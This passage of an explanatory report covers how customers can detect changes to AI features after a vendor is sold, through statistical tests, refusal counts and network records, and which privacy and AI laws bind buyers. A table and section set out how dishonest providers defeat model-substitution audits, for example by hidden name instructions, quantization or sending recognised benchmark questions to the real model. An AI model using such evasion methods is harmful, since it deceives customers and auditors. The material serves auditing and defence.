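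The test measures how much answers resemble each other within each set and across the two sets. The most efficient version counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It then calculates a distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

> distance = average match within the old answers + average match within the new answers − 2 × average match between old and new

Suppose a feature used to answer a question with "The bridge is safe" or "The bridge is sound", and now answers "The bridge looks safe" or "The span looks safe". If each word is a token, the two old answers match each other in three positions, as do the two new ones. An old answer and a new one match in two positions on average. The distance is therefore 3 + 3 − (2 × 2) = 2. Two sets of answers from an unchanged model should give a distance near zero.

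A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the distance. It shuffles the answers into two new groups and recalculates the distance, many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, and the real grouping has the largest distance of the three, so the p-value here is one in three. The tester would need many more answers to draw a conclusion.

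Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real change. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% across changes that included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. The test always detected a swap between unrelated models, but it detected a swap between two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

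The test could also detect further training. After the researchers trained a Llama model on computer code, the test detected a change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. A customer's test prompts therefore don't have to match whatever a new owner trains the model to do.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model, at nine companies offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven failed because their answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Each audit cost less than $1.

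One of Perplexity's versions was about as far from the original Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a large distance doesn't mean the answers are worse, and distance was only moderately related to accuracy on programming problems. A change after a sale also isn't necessarily caused by the sale, since a third of these endpoints differed from the reference and the study had nothing to do with changes of ownership.

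### What defeats the tests

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a dishonest provider could escape detection.

| Method | What the tester compares | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | The reply and the advertised name | A hidden instruction to give another name |
| Text classifier | Writing style and samples from known models | Quantization |
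| Benchmark | Test scores and published results | Quantization, or sending recognised test questions to the real model |
| Model Equality Testing | Many answers and a reference set | Using the substitute for only some requests |
| Log probabilities | The probabilities a model assigned to its tokens | A provider that withholds them |
| Hardware attestation | The running software and weights, as certified by the chip, and the expected ones | A provider that does not offer it |

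Text classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but they did no better than guessing at telling a model from its quantized copy. Model Equality Testing could not reliably detect quantized copies of large Llama models when a fifth of the answers came from the copy. On smaller models, it detected the copy less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from it, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues reported. A customer should therefore try a test on a known change, such as a deliberate switch of model, before relying on it to detect an unknown one.

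Honest providers can also produce different outputs from the same model. Cai and colleagues compared several services with local copies of the same models after turning off deliberate randomness. Across 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Changed wording alone is therefore not enough to show that a vendor changed the model.

Among software methods, log probabilities give the strongest evidence, but the tester needs their own copy of the model, which rules out closed models such as Claude. Hardware attestation is even more reliable, and in Cai and colleagues' trial it reduced a busy server's token output by less than 3%. The provider has to set it up, though, so a customer would have to ask for it in the contract.

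Newer tests deal with some of these weaknesses. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for legitimate differences in how providers run the same model. Its test kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 endpoints serving the advertised model, and needed a few hundred requests to detect a substitute that answered 10% of them. It also requires a local copy of the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines relays, services that pass requests on to a model supplier, much as a vendor does. It builds its references from endpoints, so it can cover Claude and GPT models, and it estimates the share of requests that went to a substitute.

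Passing such a test gives only limited reassurance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers of well-known models and warns that a pass covers only the sampled answers, so it does not certify that the reseller always provides the right model.

Most of this research is about detecting providers that secretly swap models, but a vendor's new owner may change a feature without swapping the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a service's behaviour can shift while the provider still considers the model the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) is closer to what a customer needs after a sale, because it compares a service with its own past and counts a new system prompt as a change. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) audits reasoning effort without a reference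 model. Anthropic made this type of change in March 2026, when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code.

### Testing a whole feature

An embedded feature is harder to test than a bare model because the vendor's hidden instructions, document search and routing also affect the answer. A meeting-notes tool might answer differently in October than in June simply because the firm has held 50 more meetings and the tool's search now finds different passages.

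The customer can remove some of this variation by using a separate test account with a set of documents that never changes, and by starting a new conversation for each prompt. The customer should save the complete answers, the settings and the date, and repeat the prompts at several times of day in case the vendor routes requests differently when it is busy. The customer should keep the prompts private so that nobody can tune the feature to pass the test.

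If the answers change, a few further checks can narrow down the cause.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same prompts and documents directly to the supplier's model | The model's answers are stable, but the feature's have changed | Something the vendor controls |
| Choose a named model, then let the product choose | Answers changed only when the product chooses | Routing |
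| Paste the relevant passage into the question, then let the feature find it | Answers got worse only when the feature searches | Retrieval |

These checks suggest a cause but can't prove it, because the vendor might use different instructions for each setting. The direct check also works only if the supplier keeps the same model under a name that includes a date.

### Refusals before and after

Refusals are easier to compare than whole answers because a person can count them. Suppose an insurer sends a feature the same 200 prompts about claims before and after the vendor's sale. The feature refuses 8 of them before the sale and 18 after, so the refusal rate rises from 4% to 9%. The person who marks the refusals should not know whether an answer came from before or after the sale.

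A two-proportion test shows how surprising this rise would be if the true rate had stayed the same. The two rounds together have 26 refusals in 400 answers, or 6.5%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two rounds varies by chance, is:

> √(0.065 × 0.935 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.02465

Dividing the rise of 0.05 by its standard error gives a z-score of about 2.03 and a p-value of about 0.04. Chance alone would therefore produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, in about 4% of comparisons. The result depends heavily on the number of prompts.

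| Prompts in each round | Refusals before | Refusals after | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 9 | 1.43 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 8 | 18 | 2.03 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 16 | 36 | 2.87 | 0.004 |

Even with 200 prompts in each round, the true rise could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 9.8 percentage points. If the true rates are 4% and 9%, a test of that size finds a significant difference only about half the time. The insurer would need about 380 prompts in each round for an 80% chance of finding one.

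The two-proportion test treats the rounds as separate samples, but the insurer used the same prompts in both. McNemar's test accounts for this by counting only the prompts whose result changed. If the feature still refuses the original 8 prompts and now refuses 10 more, the p-value falls to 0.002. If it now answers all 8 and refuses 18 others, the p-value is 0.08. Both cases have the same totals, so the insurer should save the result for every prompt.

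Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If the insurer runs a comparison every month for a year and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a change, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. It can avoid most of them by deciding in advance which comparison matters and by rerunning any test that gives a surprising result with new prompts.

### Adding a product that was not sold

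The refusal test can show that a feature changed, but the model supplier might have caused the change. To check, the insurer can send the same prompts to a rival product that uses the same supplier's model and has not changed owners, then subtract the rival's change from the sold product's change. This method is called difference-in-differences. Hickey and colleagues used a similar idea when they compared Twitter posts containing slurs with posts containing everyday words.

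| | Refusals before | Refusals after | Rise | Extra rise in the sold product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold product | 8 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 5 points | |
| Rival, if it also drifts | 10 of 200 | 17 of 200 | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Rival, if it stays the same | 10 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 0 points | 5 points |

If the rival's refusal rate goes up too, most of the rise probably came from something the products share. If the rival's rate stays the same, the sale becomes a more likely cause, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because that rate also varies by chance. The p-value for the extra 5 points is about 0.13. The insurer would need about 330 prompts per round, rather than 200, for the same rates to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

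Several rounds before the sale would be more useful than one, because they would show whether the two products had been changing at the same pace. The first should come before the buyer and vendor begin any joint work, which at Cursor started four months before the closing.

A sale can also affect rival products. Affeldt and Kesler (2021) found in *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions* that after a large technology company bought an app, developers of competing apps became 2.8 percentage points less likely to have released an update in the previous quarter. They don't claim that the acquisitions caused the decline. But if the acquisitions did, a rival product would be a poor guide to what would have happened without the sale, and a customer would do better to compare the product with two or three rivals than with one.

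### Following the data

A customer can check data handling by recording the network connections a product makes from the customer's devices. The record shows which servers the product contacts and how much data it sends. If a note-taking app started uploading files to its new owner's servers the week after a sale, the record would be good evidence of a new data flow. Encryption may hide the contents, though a specialist can sometimes decrypt traffic on a device they control.

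The record stops at the first server. A programmer could see code go to Cursor, for example, but not where Cursor sends it next.

Comparing old and new privacy policies is easier, and services such as the Wayback Machine have archived many of them. Douglas (2025), in *M&A Exceptionalism in Privacy Law*, studied 15 purchases that large technology companies completed between 2006 and 2023. She compared the policy in force just before each purchase closed with the first new version afterwards. If a policy had changed in the month before closing, she used the previous version instead, because the buyer might have influenced the change. Instagram, for instance, added a clause about transferring data in a merger one day before Facebook completed its purchase.

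Ten of the 15 policies changed moderately or significantly, nine of them within nine months of the closing. The effects were mixed. Facebook added advertising uses to the policies of WhatsApp, Instagram and Onavo, a data-monitoring app. Shazam, a music-recognition app that Apple bought, and BrightBytes, an education company, removed clauses saying they had no duty to respect "do not track" settings.

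Douglas chose deals in which she expected any harm to privacy to be visible, so her results don't give the rate for ordinary sales. She also didn't compare them with companies that kept their owners, and many of those companies may rewrite their policies just as often. The tenth policy, WhatsApp's, changed 689 days after the sale closed, so a customer who stopped checking after a year would have missed the change.

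A policy can also differ from what the software does. *Longitudinal Compliance Analysis of Android Applications with Privacy Policies* (2021) examined 5,240 versions of 268 Android apps from 2008 to 2016, by reading their code and running them, and found that the number of data practices missing from the policies rose steadily. *Bad Diagnosis* (2026) found that 69% of the medical apps it studied requested permissions that their stated purpose did not justify. An edit such as those Cursor made to its data-use page may therefore describe a new practice or an old one that the page had left out.

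### Apps before and after an acquisition

Affeldt and Kesler also looked at whether acquired apps ask for more data. They gathered information from Google's app store every quarter from October 2015 to October 2019 and identified 54 apps that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft had bought. They counted privacy-sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts. A permission shows what an app is allowed to collect, which may be more than it collects.

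About half of the acquired apps closed. The others became free and asked for more sensitive permissions. But Affeldt and Kesler compared 33 acquired apps with 1,143 similar ones and found that both groups had become more likely to request such permissions after the acquisitions. They suggest this may reflect a general trend, so the increase is not clear evidence that the new owners wanted more data.

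The apps that closed tended to be less intrusive than those that survived, so the average number of permissions could rise even if no surviving app requested new ones. A fair comparison has to follow the same apps throughout.

The paper's main statistical analysis covers the competitors of the acquired apps. It compares competitors whose rival had already been bought with those whose rival would be bought later, adjusting for the quarter and for lasting differences between apps. The share of competitors that requested sensitive permissions did not change, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. This supports using competitors as a comparison group for permissions, though less so for updates.

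Kummer, Mariuzzo and Zhang (2026) provide a better design for a future study of data collection. They examined 1,387 mergers and acquisitions involving American app developers in 2016 and 2017, matched these developers with similar ones, and compared how the groups changed over time. After a deal, developers launched fewer apps and put more work into maintaining existing ones. The same design could track permissions or network traffic, and its larger sample would make it easier to separate the effect of a sale from a general trend.

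All these apps predate the boom in generative AI, and permissions are a poor measure of what an AI feature collects. A chat box requires no permission, yet a customer may type a confidential question into it. A new study would have to record which servers receive the prompts and attached files.

### What outside tests cannot show

No outside test can show what a company does with data it already holds. If a new owner copied two years of a customer's prompts, stored before the sale, into a training set, the customer's devices would make no new connection and the feature might answer exactly as before. Affeldt and Kesler make a similar point about acquired apps, whose buyers can combine two companies' data without collecting more.

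The customer also can't see whether employees of the new parent company read its files, or whether a supplier deleted a prompt on time. Checking this requires access logs, storage records and training records, which only the companies or an auditor with access to their systems can examine.

Customers can sometimes catch a new owner training models on their documents by planting false information in them. A law firm could invent a client with a very unusual name, describe the client only in documents it gives the feature, and later ask the new owner's public models about that client. If a model without access to the documents or the web supplied the invented details, that would be strong evidence that it was trained on them. A failure to supply them would reveal very little, because models cannot reproduce most of the text in their training data.

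## Which promises the law makes a buyer keep or report

Outside tests cannot show whether a new owner has trained a model on old prompts, so customers depend on laws that forbid it and on officials who can demand the records. The laws that apply most directly to a sale protect personal data. Others cover the AI feature itself, but they mostly apply when the product changes rather than when it gets a new owner.

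### Privacy promises after a sale

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The agency maintains that buying a company does not cancel the privacy promises that company made when it collected people's data.

In 2014, while Facebook was buying WhatsApp, FTC official Jessica Rich wrote to both companies about WhatsApp's privacy promises, which were stricter than Facebook's. In a post about the letter, the FTC explained that both companies could break the law if WhatsApp stopped keeping those promises after the sale. A company needs "affirmative express consent" before it uses data in a way that is materially inconsistent with what it promised when it collected the data. JD Supra's *FTC Letter is a Reminder for All M&A Deals* traces this requirement to an earlier FTC case against Gateway Learning.

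A buyer must therefore either keep the promise or get permission from the people who received it, according to Benton Institute's *Mergers and privacy promises*, which summarises FTC advice from 2015. A clause that lets the vendor change its policy at any time does not remove this requirement. IAPP's *Keeping promises* describes cases in which the FTC treated material changes under such clauses as unfair even when the company had not deceived anyone.

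In February 2024 the FTC applied the same reasoning to AI. It warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms (Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive practice*, 2024).

Suppose a note-taking app promises in May not to train models on its users' notes. A new owner buys the app in August and announces prominently that training will start in September. Someone who keeps using the app can expect the new policy to cover her October notes. It does not cover her May notes unless she expressly agrees, and continued use does not count as express agreement. The new owner has to keep the two sets of notes apart or leave the older ones out of training.

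The 2024 guidance came from FTC staff and is not a binding regulation, but the position behind it has outlasted a change of administration. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson relied on the same principle in the case of 23andMe in 2025. A lawyer's article for Shumaker, *When Your SaaS Vendor Becomes an AI Company Overnight* (June 2026), still treats the guidance as current but cites no case of the FTC enforcing it against an AI vendor.

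Customers cannot sue under Section 5, so the protection depends on the FTC noticing a violation and deciding to act. A buyer can also wait before changing a policy. WhatsApp changed its privacy policy nearly two years after the sale, when few users would have remembered the letter.

### The sale of 23andMe

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding data on more than 15 million people. California's attorney general urged customers to delete their data, and so many tried that the login page went down, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Genetic promises under the microscope*. The case is a useful precedent because a regulator, a court and a buyer all had to say which promises would still apply after the sale, although it did not concern an AI feature.

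Ferguson wrote to the US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he argued 23andMe's promises "must be kept" and cited Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. He also wanted any buyer to expressly agree to follow the company's privacy policies, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Privacy Tip #438* (2025).

Section 363(b)(1) applies when a bankrupt company's privacy policy barred it from transferring customers' personal information to outsiders. The company may then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it after appointing a privacy ombudsman and holding a hearing. The court cannot approve the sale if someone shows that it would break another law.

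Attorneys general in 27 states claimed that a sale of 23andMe could violate their privacy laws. The bankruptcy court appointed Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, as privacy ombudsman. He spent more than a month interviewing the company, two bidders, creditors, regulators and lawyers for the victims of an earlier data breach, and wrote a 211-page report, according to WashU's *Richards serves as privacy ombudsman in 23andMe bankruptcy case* (2025).

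Richards could not "conclude with certainty" that a sale would comply with 23andMe's privacy policy and statements. He recommended that the company first get separate consent from its customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025). MLex's *23andMe ombudsman says sale of data could violate privacy policy, other laws* (2025) reported that he also found a sale could violate laws other than bankruptcy law. At a minimum, he wanted the buyer to honour the existing policies.

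The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million for 23andMe in May. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive Anne Wojcicki, outbid it with $305 million. The court approved the sale to TTAM on June 27, according to Ozark Radio News' *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections in 23andMe Sale*.

The Utah Attorney General's *23andMe consumer advisory* lists the most important conditions TTAM accepted: the data would stay in place under the same privacy policies, security and management, and customers could permanently delete their data at any time. State regulators could verify the deletions. TTAM also promised a privacy advisory board and an annual report to the state attorneys general, according to Privacy Daily's *23andMe Expects Sale to Former CEO Will Close in Coming Weeks* (2025).

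The Missouri Attorney General called the conditions a direct result of the states' objections. The objections probably helped, but TTAM was also bidding against a rival and needed the court's approval, so it had its own reasons to offer strong terms.

Verified deletion would be the most useful of these conditions for an AI vendor's customers, because a regulator with access to the buyer's systems can check whether the buyer has deleted the data. If the buyer only promises to follow an old policy, customers have to trust it to do so.

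Not everyone thought the conditions were enough. California's attorney general said the approved sale violated a state law requiring customers' opt-in consent, according to a Politico story quoted in *#23andMe's Data Sold to Nonprofit Run by Its Co-Founder*. J. B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen asked California to investigate TTAM. In *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy*, Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025) accept that customers might be relieved to see the founder in charge again, but argue that existing law does not fully protect genetic data and that more such sales will follow.

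Customers of an AI vendor may not get the same treatment. A vendor that isn't in bankruptcy can be sold without a bankruptcy court reviewing its privacy policy. Even in bankruptcy, Section 363(b)(1) protects only information that people provide when getting a product mainly for personal, family or household use. An engineering firm's meeting notes or a bank's source code would normally fall outside it, and the firm or bank would have to rely on its contract.

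### Rules for student data

California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act bars operators of school software from selling students' information. The ban does not apply when another company acquires the operator, as long as the operator or its successor remains bound by the law for information collected earlier.

A new owner cannot use old student records for targeted advertising or build profiles of students for purposes unrelated to school. The statute sets these limits, so the owner cannot remove them by editing a privacy policy. Several other states have similar laws.

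The California law covers products designed and marketed for schools, from kindergarten to twelfth grade, but not services for a general audience. It may therefore protect what a pupil types into a maths tutoring app made for schools, but not what she types into an ordinary chatbot during the same lesson.

### European data rules

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the promises a vendor's buyer must keep or report depend on which company decides how to use personal data. That company is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. When an employer uses a meeting-notes tool, the employer is usually the controller and the vendor is its processor.

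The vendor may then use the data only on the employer's instructions. It must also give the employer a chance to object before it adds or replaces a subprocessor, so the employer should hear if a new owner brings in another model supplier to handle personal data. If the vendor starts using the notes to train its parent's model, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis.

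The vendor of a consumer app is usually the controller. It remains the controller after a share purchase, and the GDPR has no general requirement to announce new shareholders. In an asset purchase, the buyer becomes a new controller and must normally tell people who it is and why it is using their data within a month of receiving that data.

Under the GDPR, a controller that wants to use old data for a new purpose must usually get consent or show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for the people it describes. The controller must also tell those people about the new purpose before it starts using the data that way. The GDPR is more flexible than the FTC's position in one respect, because it allows some new uses without consent.

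### When a buyer becomes the provider of an AI system

The EU's AI Act regulates AI features themselves, but its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. These include employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Code completion and ordinary meeting summaries would not normally be high-risk.

Most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways another company can become the provider.

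| What the other company does | Example after a sale |
|---|---|
| Puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system | The buyer sells the vendor's CV-screening tool under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | The buyer replaces the tool's model in a way that affects its compliance and that the original assessment did not foresee |
| Changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | The buyer turns a general chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants |

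A share purchase alone triggers none of these. If the vendor keeps selling the tool under its own name, it is still the provider, and Article 25 does not require it to tell anyone about its new parent. A new product name may not matter either if the vendor itself uses it, because the rule concerns names and trademarks that another company puts on the system.

When another company becomes the provider, the original provider loses that role but must give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. This could preserve some of the knowledge that would otherwise be lost when a vendor's staff leave after a sale. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

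Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A new owner that changed model suppliers would need such an agreement with the new supplier.

### Is a new model a substantial modification?

If the vendor itself makes a substantial modification, it remains the provider but must carry out a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many high-risk uses, including hiring, the vendor can do this check itself.

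A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a retailer that uses an AI tool to screen job applications. The tool's vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether such an update was foreseen in the original assessment.

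This gives vendors a reason to write broad assessments. A vendor that planned for "newer versions of the current model" might still need a new assessment if its owner switched to a different supplier. A vendor might avoid this if it had already tested several suppliers' models and set limits for their accuracy. Before signing a contract, a customer could ask which changes the assessment covers.

Filters raise the same question. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list the changes that can affect compliance, including replacing guardrails, changing system prompts and monitoring the system differently. The EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines when he wrote in June 2026. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from predictable rules, gave support or input to the series his paper belongs to. However, his list closely matches what a new owner can change.

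In another of his examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One vendor updates a tool that estimates surgical risk, making it more accurate for elderly patients. A separate warning system uses those risk scores to set its alarms, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The update may not count as a substantial modification of either system. A hospital whose vendor has a new owner should therefore test the systems together as well as separately.

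A similar gap affects the general-purpose models underneath these products. A company that trains such a model further becomes its provider only if it makes a large enough change. For smaller changes, responsibility seems to stay with the original developer, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Orrick warns that the model's documentation may then not be updated by anyone, even though the extra training can introduce new biases.

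### The dates now in force

Article 25 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it in July 2026, along with the other main rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply to uses such as hiring and credit from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

Most high-risk systems already on the market by those dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. If a buyer acquires a hiring tool in 2027, redesigning it before December will not bring it under the rules, but the same redesign in 2028 probably would. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

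One of the Act's rules on safety configuration took effect sooner, on December 2, 2026. It bans AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and regardless of who owns it. A buyer that removed the safeguards from an image editor, leaving it open to the kind of abuse seen with Grok, could break the law.

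The Act also sets up a register of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires providers to keep their own names and each system's trade name and intended purpose up to date. It has no field for the provider's shareholders or its model supplier, so a customer who checks the register after a share purchase might find the entry unchanged.

### New York's record of owners

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require some AI developers to report who owns them. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

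The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires each "large frontier developer" to file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the statement must name only owners of at least 50%.

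The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. In a share purchase, the same company would still own the model, but that company's list of owners would be out of date, so it would normally have to file again.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves out most vendors of embedded AI features. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A company that only sends requests to someone else's model has no duty to file, however many customers it has. A smaller developer that had trained such a model could become "large" if it were sold, because its new parent's revenue would count.

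Customers may also learn little from the filings. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the Act does not expressly require it to publish who owns them or alert customers to a sale. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, in addition to any other penalties under the Act. Over a year, the penalty would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the rule covers.

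The Act also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version and their reasons. These disclosures could reveal more about a new owner's plans, but they have to cover only risks that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A new owner would have to explain weakening protections against helping to make biological weapons, but not removing a filter for racist insults.

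### How medical devices compare

Medical-device makers already have to keep a public record of who is responsible for their products. In the United States, they register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and identify the owner or operator of each site. A new owner or operator generally has 30 days to update the record. "Owner or operator" means the company directly responsible for the site's work, so a sale of shares in a distant parent company may not change the record.

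The FDA handles changes to the device separately. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer generally needs a new clearance, whoever owns the company. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to AI software. A hospital that uses AI to read scans is therefore better protected against an unexpected change of model than an office with a meeting-notes tool. But the hospital may have to check the public register to learn about a new owner, because the registration rules do not require the manufacturer to notify its customers.

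The US law on TikTok set conditions for the sale itself and applied to apps controlled by a foreign adversary. The laws in the table apply more widely.

| Law | What triggers it | Who must be informed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Using old data in a way that breaks an earlier promise | The people who received the promise, who must consent | Data handling |
| Bankruptcy Code, Section 363(b)(1) | Selling consumers' data despite a policy against transfers | The court and a privacy ombudsman | Data handling |
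| California's student-data law | Acquiring an operator of school software | Nobody, under the successor rule | Data handling |
| GDPR | A new controller, purpose or subprocessor | The people concerned or the business customer | Data handling, and model choice if a new supplier receives personal data |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 (from December 2027) | Another company's name, substantial modification or new purpose | No general notice to customers | Parts of all four, for high-risk systems |
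| EU AI Act, ban on sexual images (since December 2026) | Offering a system without adequate safeguards | Nobody | Safety configuration |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Transfer of a frontier model or a material change in its developer's reported owners | A state office | Ownership. A separate duty covers safety frameworks for catastrophic risks |
| US device registration | A new owner or operator | The FDA, which keeps a public register | Ownership. Separate rules cover changes to the device |

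## Proposals for telling customers and regulators about a new owner

Few laws require the vendor of an ordinary AI feature to tell its customers about a new owner, so customers who want notice usually have to ask for it in their contracts. When SpaceX secured its option to buy Cursor in April 2026, analysts advised chief information officers to demand change-of-control clauses. daily.dev's *SpaceX secures option to acquire AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*, a short summary of an InfoWorld article, also lists concerns about Cursor's neutrality between models and its zero data retention agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

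A small firm that buys software through a web page could not have followed this advice. The US government, which can write its own contract terms, has gone further.

### What federal contractors must report

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that other federal agencies buy through. It published a draft contract clause on AI in March 2026, revised it in June, and issued the final version at the end of September. The clause took effect on October 19 as agency policy, and a formal rulemaking will follow.

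The June draft had the most detailed rules on notice. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that a contractor would have had to give 30 days' written notice before a planned material change, such as replacing a model or a company in the supply chain. It would also have had to report within seven days any change that weakened the model's guardrails, increased bias or made its answers worse. Each notice would have had to describe the change, its drawbacks, the services and data it affected, and any way to reverse it.

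Before replacing a model, the contractor also had to give the agency access to both the old and new models for a minimum evaluation period. Such a rule would help ordinary customers, because they could compare the two models directly even if they had never saved any of the old model's answers.

The final clause kept the seven-day rule, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The article does not mention the 30-day rule, so an agency that wants advance notice should check whether the clause includes that rule before relying on it.

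The final clause also covers more embedded AI features than the June draft, which exempted models embedded in "a common commercial product, such as a word processor". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, asked for a wider exemption for all commercial software with built-in AI in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The final version instead applies to document and productivity tools if the language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

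The examples of reportable changes that Letson and colleagues list from the June draft do not include a sale of the contractor. However, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA asked the public whether the draft dealt with foreign owners who could covertly alter a model "without changing the contracting entity". A share purchase could give a contractor a new owner while leaving the contracting entity the same.

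### Ownership reports, inventories and registers

A proposed Pentagon rule, not specific to AI, would require companies with defense contracts above $5 million to report their owners and any foreign interests, and to keep the report current during the contract, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). SmallGovCon, in *Proposed Updates to DFARS Regarding Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence*, interprets the proposal as covering every change in beneficial ownership, including a sale from one American owner to another.

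The rule would cover about 38,000 contractors. Lawyers and trade groups have warned that it could delay purchases and that its exemption for commercial contractors is unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. Many AI vendors sell ordinary commercial software, so that exemption could determine whether the rule covers them.

Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the largest model developers to report new owners to a state office. Crowell & Moring reports that the state's attorney general announced a unit in November to lead enforcement.

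An AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and software in a product, could help customers notice a change of model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, can record details of AI models, including their suppliers. By comparing two versions of the list, a customer could see that a vendor had replaced Claude with Grok, but the list would not normally show that the vendor had a new parent company.

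Public bodies that list an outside supplier's tool on Britain's register of algorithms in government are asked for the supplier's company number. Readers can use it to look up a new owner in the public record of who controls most British companies, but they have to think of checking.

The GSA clause, the Pentagon's proposal and the RAISE Act all provide for reports to governments, but none requires a vendor to tell its other customers that it has a new owner.

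### Browser extensions sold without notice

A browser extension is a small program that adds a function to a web browser, and many extensions can read the pages a user visits. Developers can sell their extensions, and Chrome installs updates automatically. The buyer of an extension can therefore put new code on thousands of computers without the users knowing that it has been sold.

QuickLens let Chrome users search for things on their screen with Google Lens. Its developer listed it for sale on October 11, 2025, two days after publishing it, according to The Hacker News' *Chrome Extension Turns Malicious* (2026). The Chrome Web Store showed a new owner on February 1, 2026. On February 17, an update added malicious code but kept the search function working.

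The QuickLens update went to about 7,000 users. It removed security protections from web pages and tried to steal cryptocurrency, SC Media reports. The extension had carried a "Featured" badge from Google, which may have reassured people who installed it. The store no longer offers QuickLens.

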